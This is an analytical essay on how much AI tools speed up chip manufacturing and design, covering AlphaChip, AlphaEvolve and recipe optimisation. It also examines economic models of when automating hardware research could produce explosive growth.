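Computational lithography distorts the patterns on a chip's masks so that they print correctly. The software starts with the chip's layout and a model of how light and resist behave. It simulates the print, shifts the edges on the mask, and repeats both steps until the error is small enough. This takes an enormous amount of computing for a chip with billions of transistors.

Nvidia's cuLitho, which TSMC has adopted, moves these calculations from ordinary processors to the kind of chips that run AI. Most of the gain comes from faster hardware rather than from AI. It still contributes to the feedback loop, because better chips shorten a step in making the next ones.

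However, calculating the masks is a short step. If it takes two weeks and the first finished chips arrive six months later, cutting the calculations to one night would make the chips arrive about 7 percent sooner. Each machine in the fab would still process the same number of wafers per hour. The fab might instead use the extra speed to calculate more accurate masks, which would improve yield rather than save time.

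AI can also take over some of the engineering work. When a simulation or a test chip shows edges landing in the wrong place, engineers look at the faulty patterns, write rules that identify similar ones, and specify a correction. Ordinary optimisation software can adjust settings that engineers chose in advance, but it can't invent a new rule. *VPEvolve* (2026) gives this job to a language model that has process manuals, tools for examining the layout, and the ability to edit the rules. The model proposes a change, a commercial mask-correction program tests it, and the model uses the result to propose another.

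The test allowed ten runs of the commercial program per case, on a benchmark derived from a freely available 45-nanometre design kit, which is several generations behind the chips AI runs on. No fab was involved. The experiment tests whether a language model can do this kind of engineering, but it does not show that TSMC would save anything.

### Searching for process recipes

Every processing step has a recipe that sets the machine's gas flows, pressure, power, temperature and time. Engineers traditionally find a good recipe by trial and error. Each trial uses up a wafer and has to be measured, so even a few trials are expensive, and computers have little data to learn from.

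*Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest between people and algorithms. The researchers, who all worked at the etching-machine maker Lam Research, built a virtual version of a plasma process so that they could give every player the same problem and compare what each one spent. The algorithms used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the trials so far and picks the next trial where the model predicts an improvement or its predictions are very uncertain.

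Human engineers did better than the algorithms in the early stages but worse later on. Engineers know roughly how plasma behaves and can find the right region quickly, while the algorithms start with very little information. Combining the two therefore worked best and cut the cost of experiments by about half, according to *EPreNet*, a 2026 paper on predicting etching results.

This was a controlled comparison, and in that respect it is better evidence than anything the consultancies offer. But it took place in a simulator, and it halved the cost of finding a recipe, not the cost of making wafers. TSMC's research and development budget was NT$141 billion in the first half of 2026. Even if AI halved all of that, the saving would equal only about 9 percent of production costs, and recipe trials are only one part of the budget.

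The contest also predates today's AI models, which may supply some of the knowledge the algorithms lacked. *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models on ALD process* (2026) tests this on atomic layer deposition, which builds up a film one very thin layer at a time by alternating two gases. The language models have to find good settings for a simulated reactor. The researchers also examine how the models reason, which matters because a model that reasons from the chemistry should need fewer trials than one that guesses.

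Researchers have also tried to produce recipes without retraining a model for each new task. *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (2025) compares AI-generated etching recipes with those of senior and junior engineers. Its results include an etch depth of 2,255.55, just inside the target range of 2,250 to 2,750, and an etch rate of 109.90, above the minimum of 100. A usable recipe must meet its specification, but a fab also needs it to keep working over thousands of wafers.

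Companies claim larger savings. Laura Matz of the materials supplier Merck KGaA told an industry conference that algorithms could halve the number of wafers needed to develop a new material, though she called this an initial estimate, Semiconductor Engineering reported. Her estimate is consistent with the result from Lam's simulator, but both come from firms that sell to fabs.

After finding a better recipe, a fab also has to prove that the change is safe before using it on customers' chips. McKinsey estimates that this takes nine to twelve months and that generative AI could cut approval times by up to 20 percent, or about two months. This may matter more to the feedback loop than a small cost saving because improvements would take effect sooner, though most of the wait would remain.

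### The 17 percent estimate

The best-known estimate for the whole factory, from McKinsey's older article, is that AI could cut manufacturing costs, including depreciation, by up to 17 percent in the long term (four or more years). The article appears to date from about 2021, since it uses 2019 capital spending as the current figure and mentions the COVID-19 crisis. It is based on a survey of chipmakers and a list of possible uses, and it doesn't report before-and-after measurements from fabs.

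Only about 30 percent of the companies in the survey said they were already getting value from AI, while the rest were stuck in trials. McKinsey estimated the industry's total gain at $5 billion to $8 billion a year, about a tenth of what it thought possible. So the 17 percent was a projection that assumed companies would adopt nearly everything on the list and that it would all work.

Taken at face value, a 17 percent saving would let a manufacturer make about 20 percent more chips for the same money:

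*1 / (1 − 0.17) − 1 ≈ 0.20*

An industry growing by 14 percent a year adds that much output in about 17 months. After the manufacturer makes the saving, growth returns to its former rate unless more savings follow.

Buyers would gain less, because production costs were only 33 percent of TSMC's revenue in the first half of 2026. Even if the company cut those costs by 17 percent and passed on the full saving, its prices would fall by 5.6 percent and its customers could buy about 6 percent more for the same money. The rest of the price covers research, taxes, overheads and above all profit, none of which changes when a fab runs more efficiently.

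McKinsey's newer article allows a rough check of the 17 percent figure. It reports that generative AI typically raises equipment throughput by 3 to 5 percent, cuts material costs by 3 to 5 percent and raises the productivity of people who work on equipment by 20 percent. With TSMC's cost shares, the midpoints of the first two ranges would save about 2.6 percent of production costs. If the labour gain applied to every production employee and TSMC cut its payroll to match, the saving would be nearly 6 percent. These estimates rest on a consultancy's claims and leave out savings from older kinds of AI, but they are much closer to the "few percent" view than to 17 percent.

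McKinsey's estimates for the whole industry have also become smaller relative to its size. In the older article, McKinsey estimated $85 billion to $95 billion a year, nearly a fifth of the industry's revenue at the time. In the newer one, it estimates savings of up to $134 billion within five to seven years, about 8 percent of the $1.6 trillion market it forecasts by 2030. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, and much of the growth in revenue comes from high prices for AI chips, so the comparison shows only that the newer claim is more modest relative to revenue.

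TSMC's accounts don't show whether AI has lowered its production costs. Those costs fell as a share of revenue, from 41 percent in the first half of 2025 to 33 percent a year later, because revenue grew by 36 percent while costs rose by 8 percent. Higher prices, fuller fabs and a shift to newer processes could all produce this pattern without AI. To isolate AI's effect, TSMC would have to compare similar production lines with and without the tools, and its annual report contains no such comparison.

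### Yield gains and their ceiling

Cost savings are arguably less important than gains in yield. If yield rises from 60 to 80 percent, the same wafers give a third more working chips without any new machines, a far larger gain than any plausible saving on chemicals or wages. Customers who pay by the wafer get the extra chips at almost no added cost, so the gain goes to them rather than to the manufacturer's profit margin.

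Yield can't pass 100 percent, however, so further improvement can add at most a quarter more good chips when yield is 80 percent, and a ninth more when it is 90. AI also doesn't account for all of the first third, since fabs have always raised the yield of a new process as engineers find and fix its problems. AI's contribution depends on how much sooner it gets them there.

Suppose yield would normally climb steadily from 60 to 80 percent over a year and then stay there, averaging 70 percent for that year. If AI cuts the climb to six months, the average rises to 75 percent, which means about 7 percent more working chips that year. AI adds nothing after the first year, so the gain over three years averages about 2 percent. Each new process would bring another gain, but the gains would not grow unless AI kept shortening the climb.

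AI could do more if it also raised the final yield, or rescued a process that engineers would otherwise have abandoned. Joseph Ervin of Lam Research, speaking at the same conference as Matz, argued that virtual models of a process let engineers solve several yield problems at once instead of one after another. This is plausible, particularly for new processes in which many steps affect each other, but Lam sells such models, and Ervin gave no measured yields.

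Figures from the fabs themselves are scarce. TSMC (2026) told shareholders that its 2-nanometre process entered volume production at the end of 2025 "with good yield" and that it expected output to increase fast. The process brought in about 3 percent of wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026. TSMC didn't give the yield as a percentage. Outsiders also can't tell whether AI made any difference without knowing how quickly earlier processes improved. Even with excellent models, engineers have to confirm each fix on real wafers, which take months to finish.

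## What AI tools add to chip design

A chip company pays for a design once, whereas every extra wafer adds to production costs. If its engineers get 10 percent more computing out of the same area of silicon, every wafer with the new design provides that gain without a new fab. Better designs can help even while memory or packaging limits the number of AI chips, because each finished chip does more work. However, they don't improve chips already in service.

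Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* puts the time to design a leading-edge chip at 18 to 36 months. It puts the cost of a 3-nanometre design at $600 million to $650 million, roughly 50 to 70 percent of it for labour. Sequoia has invested in Ricursive, a start-up that wants to automate design, so it has a reason to make design look slow and expensive. Even on these figures, halving the labour cost would save at most about $230 million per design. Saving that much on four designs in a year would equal less than 2 percent of the $52 billion that the largest AI chip designers spent on components in 2025. Whether AI produces better designs, or produces them sooner, matters much more for the feedback loop.

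### Where AI enters the design

Designers start with the architecture, which sets how many arithmetic units the chip has, how much memory sits next to them, and how data moves between the two. They compare options in simulations, and AI can search far more options than a team of people can. One choice is what a cache, a small and fast memory, should discard when it fills up. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the company's AI system for improving code found more efficient rules for this in two days, a task that had previously taken people months. *AlphaEvolve* doesn't give the resulting gain in speed or make clear whether the rules apply to hardware or software caches.

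Next, engineers write the chip's logic in a hardware language such as Verilog. Language models can write or improve this code. Reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and learns to favour those that score well, can design small circuits directly. According to an Nvidia article republished by the electronics site ALLPCB, Nvidia's Hopper chips contain nearly 13,000 instances of AI-designed circuits. An AI-designed adder for 64-bit numbers was 25 percent smaller than the version from a leading design tool. But adders are tiny, and if such circuits filled 4 percent of a chip, shrinking them all by a quarter would shrink the whole chip by only 1 percent.

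Verification checks that the logic does what the architects intended. Engineers simulate the design on huge numbers of test cases and, for smaller parts, prove mathematically that two versions behave the same. AI can write tests and help trace failures. Missing a bug is expensive, since fixing it in a finished chip can mean new masks and several more months in the fab.

Physical layout then turns the logic into a map of the chip. Engineers place the macros, which are large ready-made blocks such as memories, and the standard cells, which are small groups of transistors that each do one simple operation. Then they route the wires. Long wires slow signals and use more power, so a good layout makes a better chip from the same logic. When the layout is ready, the company sends the design to the foundry, a step called tape-out.

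### How AlphaChip places blocks

The best-known AI tool for layout is Google's AlphaChip, which the company's researchers introduced in 2020 and published in *Nature* in 2021. It decides where the macros go. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, explain the steps. The software divides the chip's area into a grid and bundles the standard cells into clusters. A neural network puts down the macros one at a time, each in the centre of a grid cell. A simpler program then positions the clusters, and the software scores the complete layout. With the weights that Cheng and colleagues used, the score is

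*cost = wire length + ½ × density + ½ × congestion*

Density reflects how tightly the components are packed, and congestion reflects how many wires must run through the same space. The network's reward is the negative of the cost, so over many attempts it learns to choose placements that lead to a low cost.

The network gets no reward until it has finished a layout, so it has difficulty learning which placements helped. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) therefore criticises AlphaChip for needing a great many attempts to learn (low sample efficiency).

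Google's answer is to pre-train the network on other blocks before it starts on a new one. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports a test on Ariane, an open-source processor, in which a network without pre-training took 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one produced in 6. If this holds generally, every chip Google designs makes the next one easier to lay out, which is a small feedback loop.

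### What Google reports

Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in the v5e version of its AI chip, the TPU, then 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium. It also used seven in Axion, a general-purpose processor. These counts come from Goldie and two colleagues, who all worked on AlphaChip. They say that in each TPU generation AlphaChip placed a larger share of the blocks and beat human experts by a wider margin. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* adds that MediaTek, another chip designer, extended the method and improved its chips' power use, performance and area. The layout counts don't measure how much faster or more efficient the finished chips are, though.

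Goldie and colleagues also describe a blind comparison from May 2020 on 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked the layouts without knowing who or what had made them, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program by 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. It also ranked first more often than the human experts. This is the most direct evidence for Google's claims, but Google ran the study, and the versions of the commercial programs it tested are now more than six years old.

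### The dispute over AlphaChip

Igor Markov, a chip design researcher, published a critique in *Communications of the ACM* in November 2024 that drew on the *Nature* paper and two studies critical of it. Goldie and colleagues say he accused the AlphaChip team of cherry-picking and misreporting results, and suggested that Google might be putting inferior layouts into its TPUs to support the paper. They deny all of this and say Markov failed to disclose that he had co-written one of the two studies and held a senior job at Synopsys, which sells competing software. *Nature* investigated his concerns and published an addendum in September 2024, which they say upheld the work.

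Google seems unlikely to weaken a multibillion-dollar chip project for the sake of a research paper. The TPU team's continued use of AlphaChip is therefore fairly good evidence that its layouts were competitive with the team's other options, but it doesn't show that only AI could have produced them.

Cheng and colleagues tested this by running AlphaChip against other methods on public designs. Goldie and colleagues rejected the first tests, from 2023, because AlphaChip had not been pre-trained. They compared this to judging a Go program that had never seen a game of Go. They also objected that the tests used too little computing power, stopped training too early and relied on old 45- and 12-nanometre processes.

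These were reasonable complaints, and the updated tests address most of them. Cheng and colleagues started from Google's pre-trained model, trained for up to twice as long as Google suggests, and added 7-nanometre designs. They ran 256 processes in parallel to collect experience, up from 26 but still half the number in the *Nature* paper. They argue that using fewer processes affects only speed.

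These tests mainly compared AlphaChip with simulated annealing, a method from 1983. Simulated annealing changes the layout at random and keeps the changes that help, along with a few that hurt, so that it doesn't get stuck early. Its layouts scored better than pre-trained AlphaChip's on the optimization objective in six of nine cases and had shorter wires in seven. AlphaChip did better on total timing violations, a measure of how late signals arrive, in six of nine. Human experts generally beat AlphaChip on the larger designs.

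The results for Google's public 7-nanometre version of Ariane show why the two sides can look at the same layouts and disagree:

| Method | Cost (lower is better) | Estimated wire length | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.761 | 0.94 m | 55 hours |
| Simulated annealing | 0.750 | 0.80 m | 11 hours |
| Cadence's commercial program | 0.946 | 0.75 m | About 1 minute |
| Human expert | 1.126 | 0.93 m | Not reported |

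On the score that AlphaChip tries to minimise, the human layout is almost 50 percent worse than AlphaChip's, yet its wires are slightly shorter. Cadence's program also scores worse, but its wires are about a fifth shorter. Cheng and colleagues found that the score correlates only weakly with the power and speed of the final design. Goldie and colleagues had already responded to a similar finding by arguing that imperfect targets are normal in machine learning, and that language models, for instance, train by guessing the next word. That is true, but the imperfect target is a problem if AlphaChip scores better on it and still produces worse chips.

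The differences between layouts are also fairly small. On BlackParrot, a four-core processor in a 45-nanometre process, the best layout used about 3 percent less power than AlphaChip's. Timing varied more. If the slowest signal sets the clock speed, BlackParrot could run about 10 percent faster with the human expert's layout than with AlphaChip's, while on Ariane in the same process the two would tie. Choosing the best available layout is worthwhile, but each chip design can gain from it only once.

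Goldie and colleagues consider it unfair to compare their method with commercial programs that came out years later and might have borrowed from it. Their objection is reasonable for judging whether AlphaChip was an advance in 2020. But the feedback loop depends on how much AI adds to the best alternative today, so the newer programs are the right comparison here.

AlphaChip quite possibly does better on TPUs than on public designs, since Google pre-trained the model on 20 TPU blocks and the public designs are different kinds of processor. Nobody outside Google can check this, because Google keeps those blocks secret. A second team at Google reproduced the *Nature* results, but Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction by outsiders as of November 2025. Goldie and colleagues' reply came out before the updated tests, so it doesn't address them.

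### AlphaEvolve in circuits and in code

AlphaEvolve, a more general tool from Google DeepMind, uses language models to propose changes to a program and automatic tests to score each version (*AlphaEvolve*, 2025). It stores the versions and starts the next round from the promising ones. It can therefore work on any problem where a computer can score the answer, such as designing small circuits.

AlphaEvolve found unneeded bits in a TPU circuit that multiplies matrices and rewrote the Verilog code without them. Fewer bits generally mean fewer transistors and wires. Once the new circuit had passed checks that its results were still correct, Google put it into an upcoming TPU. By May 2026, Google DeepMind was using AlphaEvolve regularly to design the next generation of TPUs. Its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, described a circuit in those chips as counterintuitive but efficient. Neither announcement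 gives figures for how much the circuits improved in area, power or speed. Engineers had already heavily optimised the 2025 matrix circuit, so its improvement may well be small.

Google did publish figures for software. AlphaEvolve made one kernel (a small program that a chip runs over and over) 23 percent faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 percent. Those figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5 percent of training time. AlphaEvolve also sped up a version of FlashAttention, another widely used kernel, by up to 32.5 percent. It improved the scheduling of data centre work too, which recovers 0.7 percent of Google's computing power worldwide.

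| Tool and task | Part of | Design or engineering time | Performance gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, TPU layouts | Hardware | Months to hours, according to its creators | Disputed |
| Nvidia's 64-bit adder | Hardware | Not reported | 25% smaller circuit |
| AlphaEvolve, TPU circuit | Hardware | Not reported | Fewer bits, size of gain not reported |
| AlphaEvolve, Gemini kernel | Software | Weeks to days | 23% faster kernel, 1% less training time |
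| AlphaEvolve, FlashAttention | Software | Not reported | Up to 32.5% faster |
| AlphaEvolve, data centre scheduling | Software | Not reported | 0.7% of computing power recovered |

Only the hardware rows belong to the chip technology loop. A faster kernel immediately helps chips already in service, but it does not improve newly made chips. The software gains can still help indirectly by freeing computing power that Google could use for chip design.

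This distinction is easy to lose. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), for example, counts both better algorithms and better hardware as AI research and development. It also points out that public evidence on how far AI has automated such work depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Google has released percentages for software but none for the TPU circuits, so outsiders can't calculate a hardware loop gain from AlphaEvolve.

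### Selling automated design

Synopsys and Cadence, which sell much of the software that chip designers use, have both added AI to it, which spreads any gain across the industry instead of leaving it with Google or Nvidia. Synopsys advertises that its DSO.ai tool lowers chips' power use and gets them to market faster. But a vendor's comparison with its own older software doesn't isolate what AI contributes, because vendors also improve their ordinary algorithms. The one-minute result from Cadence's program shows how good those algorithms have become.

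Goldie and Mirhoseini have since left to found Ricursive Intelligence, which wants to automate much more of chip design than layout. Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised on the deal, reports that the company raised $300 million in January 2026 at a $4 billion valuation. Nvidia's venture capital arm was among the investors. Peddie, in *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design*, says that Ricursive had fewer than ten employees at the time and that it promises to cut design time from years to weeks. He also cites critics who say that AI has so far improved itself only on narrow tasks. The valuation shows that investors take the idea seriously, but it is a bet on future designs. Ricursive's founders also have an interest in how people judge AlphaChip.

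The founders' record so far concerns one stage of chip design, floorplanning, which is the arrangement of a chip's large blocks. Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence's Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future* credits AlphaChip with cutting this stage from months to hours, but human experts needed less than 12 hours per design in Cheng and colleagues' tests. The "months" presumably cover larger chips and many rounds of revision, since engineers redo the floorplan whenever the logic changes. A tool that produces a new layout overnight would help with those revisions, even if no single layout were better than a person's.

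Cutting design time from "years to weeks" would require AI to handle architecture and verification as well, reliably enough that a company would pay for masks based on its work. AI agents have not yet shown that they can do this.

### What a faster design cycle is worth

Suppose a new chip takes 36 months from concept to deployment, of which design takes 18, and each generation doubles performance. Suppose also that work on the next chip begins only when the last one is in service. If AI halves the design time, the cycle falls from 36 months to 27:

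*yearly improvement before: 2^(12/36) − 1 ≈ 26 percent*

*yearly improvement after: 2^(12/27) − 1 ≈ 36 percent*

Over nine years, the company completes four generations instead of three, so its chips are 16 times as good instead of 8 times. This is a much bigger effect than a 3 percent saving in a fab, but it depends on AI speeding up all of design. If layout takes 3 of the 18 months and AI makes only layout instantaneous, the cycle falls to 33 months and the yearly improvement rises to 29 percent.

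Each further halving of the design time raises the yearly improvement by less. A second halving would raise it from 36 to 45 percent, and a third to 51 percent. Even if design took no time, the company would still need 18 months to make, test and install the chips, which would limit improvement to 59 percent a year.

The gain per generation may also shrink. Part of each doubling comes from the foundry's new manufacturing process, which the foundry introduces on its own schedule. If process and design contribute equally and only design speeds up, performance improves by 31 percent a year rather than 36. Shorter cycles also leave architects less time to develop new ideas and to learn how customers use the last chip. If each generation improved performance by 68 percent instead of 100, the 27-month cycle would improve performance no faster than the old one.

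The assumption that each design waits for the previous one to finish is also doubtful. According to Goldie and colleagues' timeline, TPU designs with AlphaChip layouts taped out in August 2020, September 2021 and October 2022, about 13 months apart. If a leading-edge design takes at least 18 months, as Sequoia says, Google must have been working on more than one at once. Large companies can do this by running parallel teams.

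When chip designs overlap, halving the design time makes each chip arrive nine months earlier, or lets it include ideas that are nine months newer, but doesn't automatically shorten the interval between chips. In the example, the chips on sale at any given time are about 19 percent better than they would have been, while the yearly improvement stays at 26 percent. To improve its chips faster, the company would have to launch them more often, and its customers and foundry would have to keep up.

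## Returns to hardware research and the case for explosive growth

Most of the gains that companies have measured so far in fabs and chip design are a few percent each. People who think the chip technology loop could produce explosive growth rely instead on the long record of semiconductor research. Since the early 1970s, engineers have doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, a pace known as Moore's Law. Their research effort grew too, but much more slowly. If research is this productive, AI might have to do only a modest share of it before each improvement in chips leads to a larger one.

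### How fast ideas get harder to find

Economists describe research with an "idea production function", which relates the progress of a technology to the effort that goes into it. The version that matters here is

*growth rate of the technology = α × S / A^β*

S is research effort, such as the number of researchers. A is the level the technology has reached, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and α is a constant. The exponent β (beta) sets how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology growing at the same percentage rate forever. If β is 0.2, then to maintain that rate the industry needs about 15 percent more researchers each time A doubles, because 2 to the power of 0.2 is about 1.15.

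In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Clancy imagines a cook who invents one recipe a year. That is 10 percent growth when there are 10 recipes, but only 1 percent when there are 100. This corresponds to a β of 1, where the cook keeps inventing at the same pace but each recipe adds proportionally less. With a β of 0.2, starting from one a year at 10 recipes, the cook would invent about six a year at 100, presumably because old recipes suggest new ones. With a β of 3.1, the next recipe after the 100th would take more than a century.

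In the best-known measurement for chips, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that keeping up Moore's Law takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) explain the method in detail in an earlier working-paper version. They measure the technology by the number of transistors on a chip. Doubling every two years means growth of 35 percent a year with continuous compounding, or 41 percent from one year to the next.

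Research effort is harder to measure because companies report their spending, not how many useful researchers they have. Bloom and colleagues collected the research budgets of 30 chipmakers and 11 equipment makers from around the world. They divided the total by the average income of American men with a college degree to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. Labs also buy machines and materials, but dividing by income makes budgets from different decades comparable.

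By this measure, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while the pace of progress stayed about the same. Each researcher's contribution to the growth rate therefore fell by 6.8 percent a year. Dividing that decline by the growth rate of the technology gives

*β = 6.8 / 35 ≈ 0.2*

Counting doublings gives the same result. Research effort doubled a little over four times in those 43 years, while transistor counts doubled more than 21 times. Each doubling of effort thus came with about five doublings of the technology, and that ratio is r, the returns to research. The definition of r uses cumulative effort, but when effort grows at a steady rate, cumulative effort grows at the same rate, so r equals 1/β.

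Bloom and colleagues found a far lower β for chips than for almost anything else they studied. They put β at 3.4 for the American economy as a whole, and at 4.5 or 7.2 for corn yields, depending on which research they count. Research productivity in chips fell so quickly because the industry expanded its research so quickly, and demand for better chips was strong enough to make the extra effort worthwhile. Even so, people usually cite the study as bad news. Soft Machines' *Eroom's law strikes again* borrows the name "Eroom's law", which is Moore spelled backwards, for the ever larger effort that each advance demands.

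The estimate depends on whose research counts. The last two columns below come from dividing the study's rates of decline by 35 percent:

| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | β | Returns to research (1/β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 0.19 | 5.1 |
| Only the share of each budget that matches the firm's semiconductor patents | 8-fold | 0.14 | 7.3 |
| Broad count, with less weight on conglomerates and memory makers | 26-fold | 0.22 | 4.6 |
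| Intel alone | 347-fold | 0.39 | 2.6 |

The Intel row is not a sensible estimate for the industry, because Intel accounted for only 0.4 percent of the sample's research spending in 1971. Even in that row, returns are well above 1.

Doubling the number of researchers overnight might not double the flow of ideas, since some would duplicate each other's work. Bloom and colleagues tested a version of the function in which extra researchers count for less. In that version, research productivity falls by 5.1 percent a year instead of 6.8 percent. The returns to research stay at about 5, though, because they depend only on how fast effort and technology grew.

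### The explosion condition

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) put this function into a model of the whole economy in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. They use a β of 0.2 for hardware, about 1 for software and 3.1 for the economy as a whole.

Consider hardware alone. AI does a share f of hardware research, and AI effort grows in step with the quality of chips. Chips that are 1 percent better then bring f percent more research effort, but they also make further progress β percent harder. Progress speeds up if the first effect is larger than the second:

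*f / β > 1*

With a β of 0.2, the threshold is an automation share of 20 percent, since 0.2/0.2 = 1. The returns to research, r, equal 1/β, so the expression on the left is the automation share multiplied by r. This product is a loop gain, which rises with both the share of research AI does and the returns to that research.

With several sectors, the terms add up:

*hardware share / 0.2 + software share / 1 + share of other research / 3.1 + economic loop > 1*

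The economic loop is the effect of higher output, which pays for more research. If AI does the same share f of the work everywhere, the condition gives these thresholds:

| Where AI does a share f of the work | Sum of the terms | Share at which growth explodes |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware research | 5f | 20% |
| Hardware and software research | 5f + f = 6f | 17% |
| All sectors | About 7.5f | 13% |

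Research in the rest of the economy adds only f/3.1, which by itself would lower the threshold from 17 to 16 percent. The economic loop accounts for the remaining drop to 13 percent. In a textbook growth model where capital earns a third of income and AI also does a share f of ordinary work, the sum is about 7.5f, which is consistent with the 13 percent threshold.

One percentage point of automation in hardware research has the same effect as five points in software research, or about 15 in other research. By these figures, a fairly small amount of automation at Nvidia, TSMC and ASML could matter as much as a great deal at the AI companies, although most of the debate about automated AI research concerns software.

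Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also ran a simple simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI progress. When AI did all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, growth reached a singularity within six years. The condition accounts for the singularity. Software contributes 1/1 = 1, hardware adds 0.05/0.2 = 0.25, and everything else adds a little under 0.1, for a total of about 1.3.

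So the simulated explosion comes mostly from software, with chips helping it reach the threshold. That makes the result sensitive to the returns to software research. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill cite 0.5 to 2 as a reasonable range for these returns, after allowing for the limited computing power available for experiments. At 0.5, the total falls to 0.8 and there is no explosion. At 2, the total is 2.3 and the singularity presumably comes sooner. The six-year figure is best read as an example of how quickly such a model can reach a singularity when its inputs are favourable.

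### Forethought's estimate for chip technology

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, the Forethought researchers, reach a value of r for chip technology by a somewhat different route. They measure progress in computing operations per dollar instead of transistors, so savings in energy count as well as cheaper chips. Then they adjust the number several times:

| Step | r |
|---|---|
| All inputs to hardware research, from an earlier report by Davidson | About 5 |
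| Human thinking only, assuming it makes up 60 percent of the inputs | About 3 |
| Better chips also allow developers to train more capable AI | About 6 |
| The easiest improvements have gone | About 4 |

They would lower the last figure somewhat further because some experts think current chip technology is close to fundamental limits, though they don't say by how much. They conclude that r is still "comfortably above 1".

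The second step also affects the thresholds. Research budgets pay for salaries, test wafers, prototypes and lab machines, and an AI that replaces an engineer doesn't replace the materials or equipment. If thinking is 60 percent of research inputs, AI has to do a third of the thinking to account for 20 percent of the research.

The third step looks the most fragile. Doubling the number of researchers gives twice as much thinking of the same quality, whereas doubling computing power per dollar lets a company run twice as many copies of an AI and also train a better one. Davidson had estimated that doubling the size of a training run multiplies the useful work done by each operation by two to four. The Forethought estimate uses the lower figure, and even that doubles r. Without this step, r would be about 2 after the same later adjustment, which is still above 1 but leaves much less room for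 other mistakes.

The three researchers very roughly put the odds that this loop accelerates by itself at 65 percent. That is lower than one might expect when the central estimate of r is 4, several times the threshold. The caution seems about right, because the estimate is based on one industry's past and applied to AI researchers, which nobody has yet employed on this scale. Including the software loop raises the odds to about 75 percent.

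### What else made chips better

All these estimates credit the whole improvement in chips to research. But factories also get better at making chips by making more of them, which economists call learning by doing. Larger factories spread their fixed costs over more chips. Ideas also come from outside the industry, for example from materials science, and don't appear in any chipmaker's budget.

Bloom and colleagues conclude that outside ideas are not a problem for their study. Such ideas would make chipmakers' research look more productive than it is, yet its measured productivity still fell sharply. This is a fair defence of the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. But the case for explosive growth depends on high returns to research, and outside ideas make those returns look higher than they are.

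If half of the past doublings came from something other than the industry's own research, r would fall from 5 to 2.5, and the threshold for hardware would rise from 20 to 40 percent. Some of that half might still be part of the feedback loop, because cheaper chips sell in larger numbers, which gives factories more practice. But factories gain that practice only as fast as they process wafers, however quickly AI does the research.

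Other errors would make r too low. Clancy considers the objection that semiconductor research has many goals besides fitting more transistors on a chip. If engineers now spend more of their time on other goals, such as saving power, then the effort behind Moore's Law has grown less than 18-fold, and each unit of it has achieved more. He doubts that this could explain all of the apparent fall in research productivity, because the share of research devoted to transistor density would have to have fallen from 100 percent to about 5 percent. But a smaller shift is quite plausible, and it would raise r. The narrow count in the first table, which gives an r of about 7, partly corrects for it.

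Clancy points out that research money buys both people and equipment, and that the equipment improves as the economy grows. An engineer in 2014 had far better microscopes and computers than one in 1971. The historical returns therefore come from four decades in which people and equipment grew together. If AI multiplied the thinking a thousandfold in a few years while the number of test wafers stayed the same, the returns could well be much lower, and we can't tell from the historical record how much lower.

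### If Moore's Law slows

Bloom and colleagues studied Moore's Law up to 2014 and assumed a constant rate of progress. They knew that some engineers thought progress was slowing, but remarked that "there always seems to be such discussion". Soft Machines treats the slowdown in computing power growth as real and attributes much of it to the unsustainable growth in research effort.

A slowdown would raise β. As a rough guide, if research effort kept growing by 6.8 percent a year while progress slowed from 35 to 20 percent, r would fall to about 3 and the threshold would rise to 34 percent. r would fall to 1 only if progress slowed to about 7 percent a year.

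The claim that the loop would accelerate if AI did all the research is more secure than the claim that 20 percent automation is enough. The first holds even with quite large errors in β, because r starts at 5 and only needs to stay above 1. The second only just holds at a β of 0.2, and almost any correction for learning by doing or slower scaling would make it false.

Transistor counts are also only part of what makes an AI chip useful. Designers can get more computing out of the same number of transistors by arranging them better, so computing per dollar could keep growing for a while after growth in transistor counts slows. But β will probably rise as the easy improvements run out, and how long any acceleration lasts depends on how far away the physical limits are.

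### What counts as an automated task

By one way of counting, chip design passed 20 percent automation long ago. Software has laid out the wires between transistors for decades, along with doing much of the simulation and checking, yet the industry still needed 18 times the research effort to keep up its pace. If 20 percent automation is enough for explosive growth, it is unclear why that growth has not already happened.

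The automation share in the condition measures how much total research effort rises when AI effort rises by 1 percent, not the number of tasks AI does. AlphaChip can therefore place every large block on a chip while people still do almost all hardware research.

The historical figures also already include past help from computers. Suppose better chips had always supplied 10 percent of research effort, in this sense. Ideas would then have been getting harder to find somewhat faster than the historical figures show, with a true β of 0.28, because help from computers offset some of the difficulty. The loop would explode once computers' total share passed 28 percent, 18 points more than before. On this reading, the old software did create a feedback loop, but it stayed well below the threshold.

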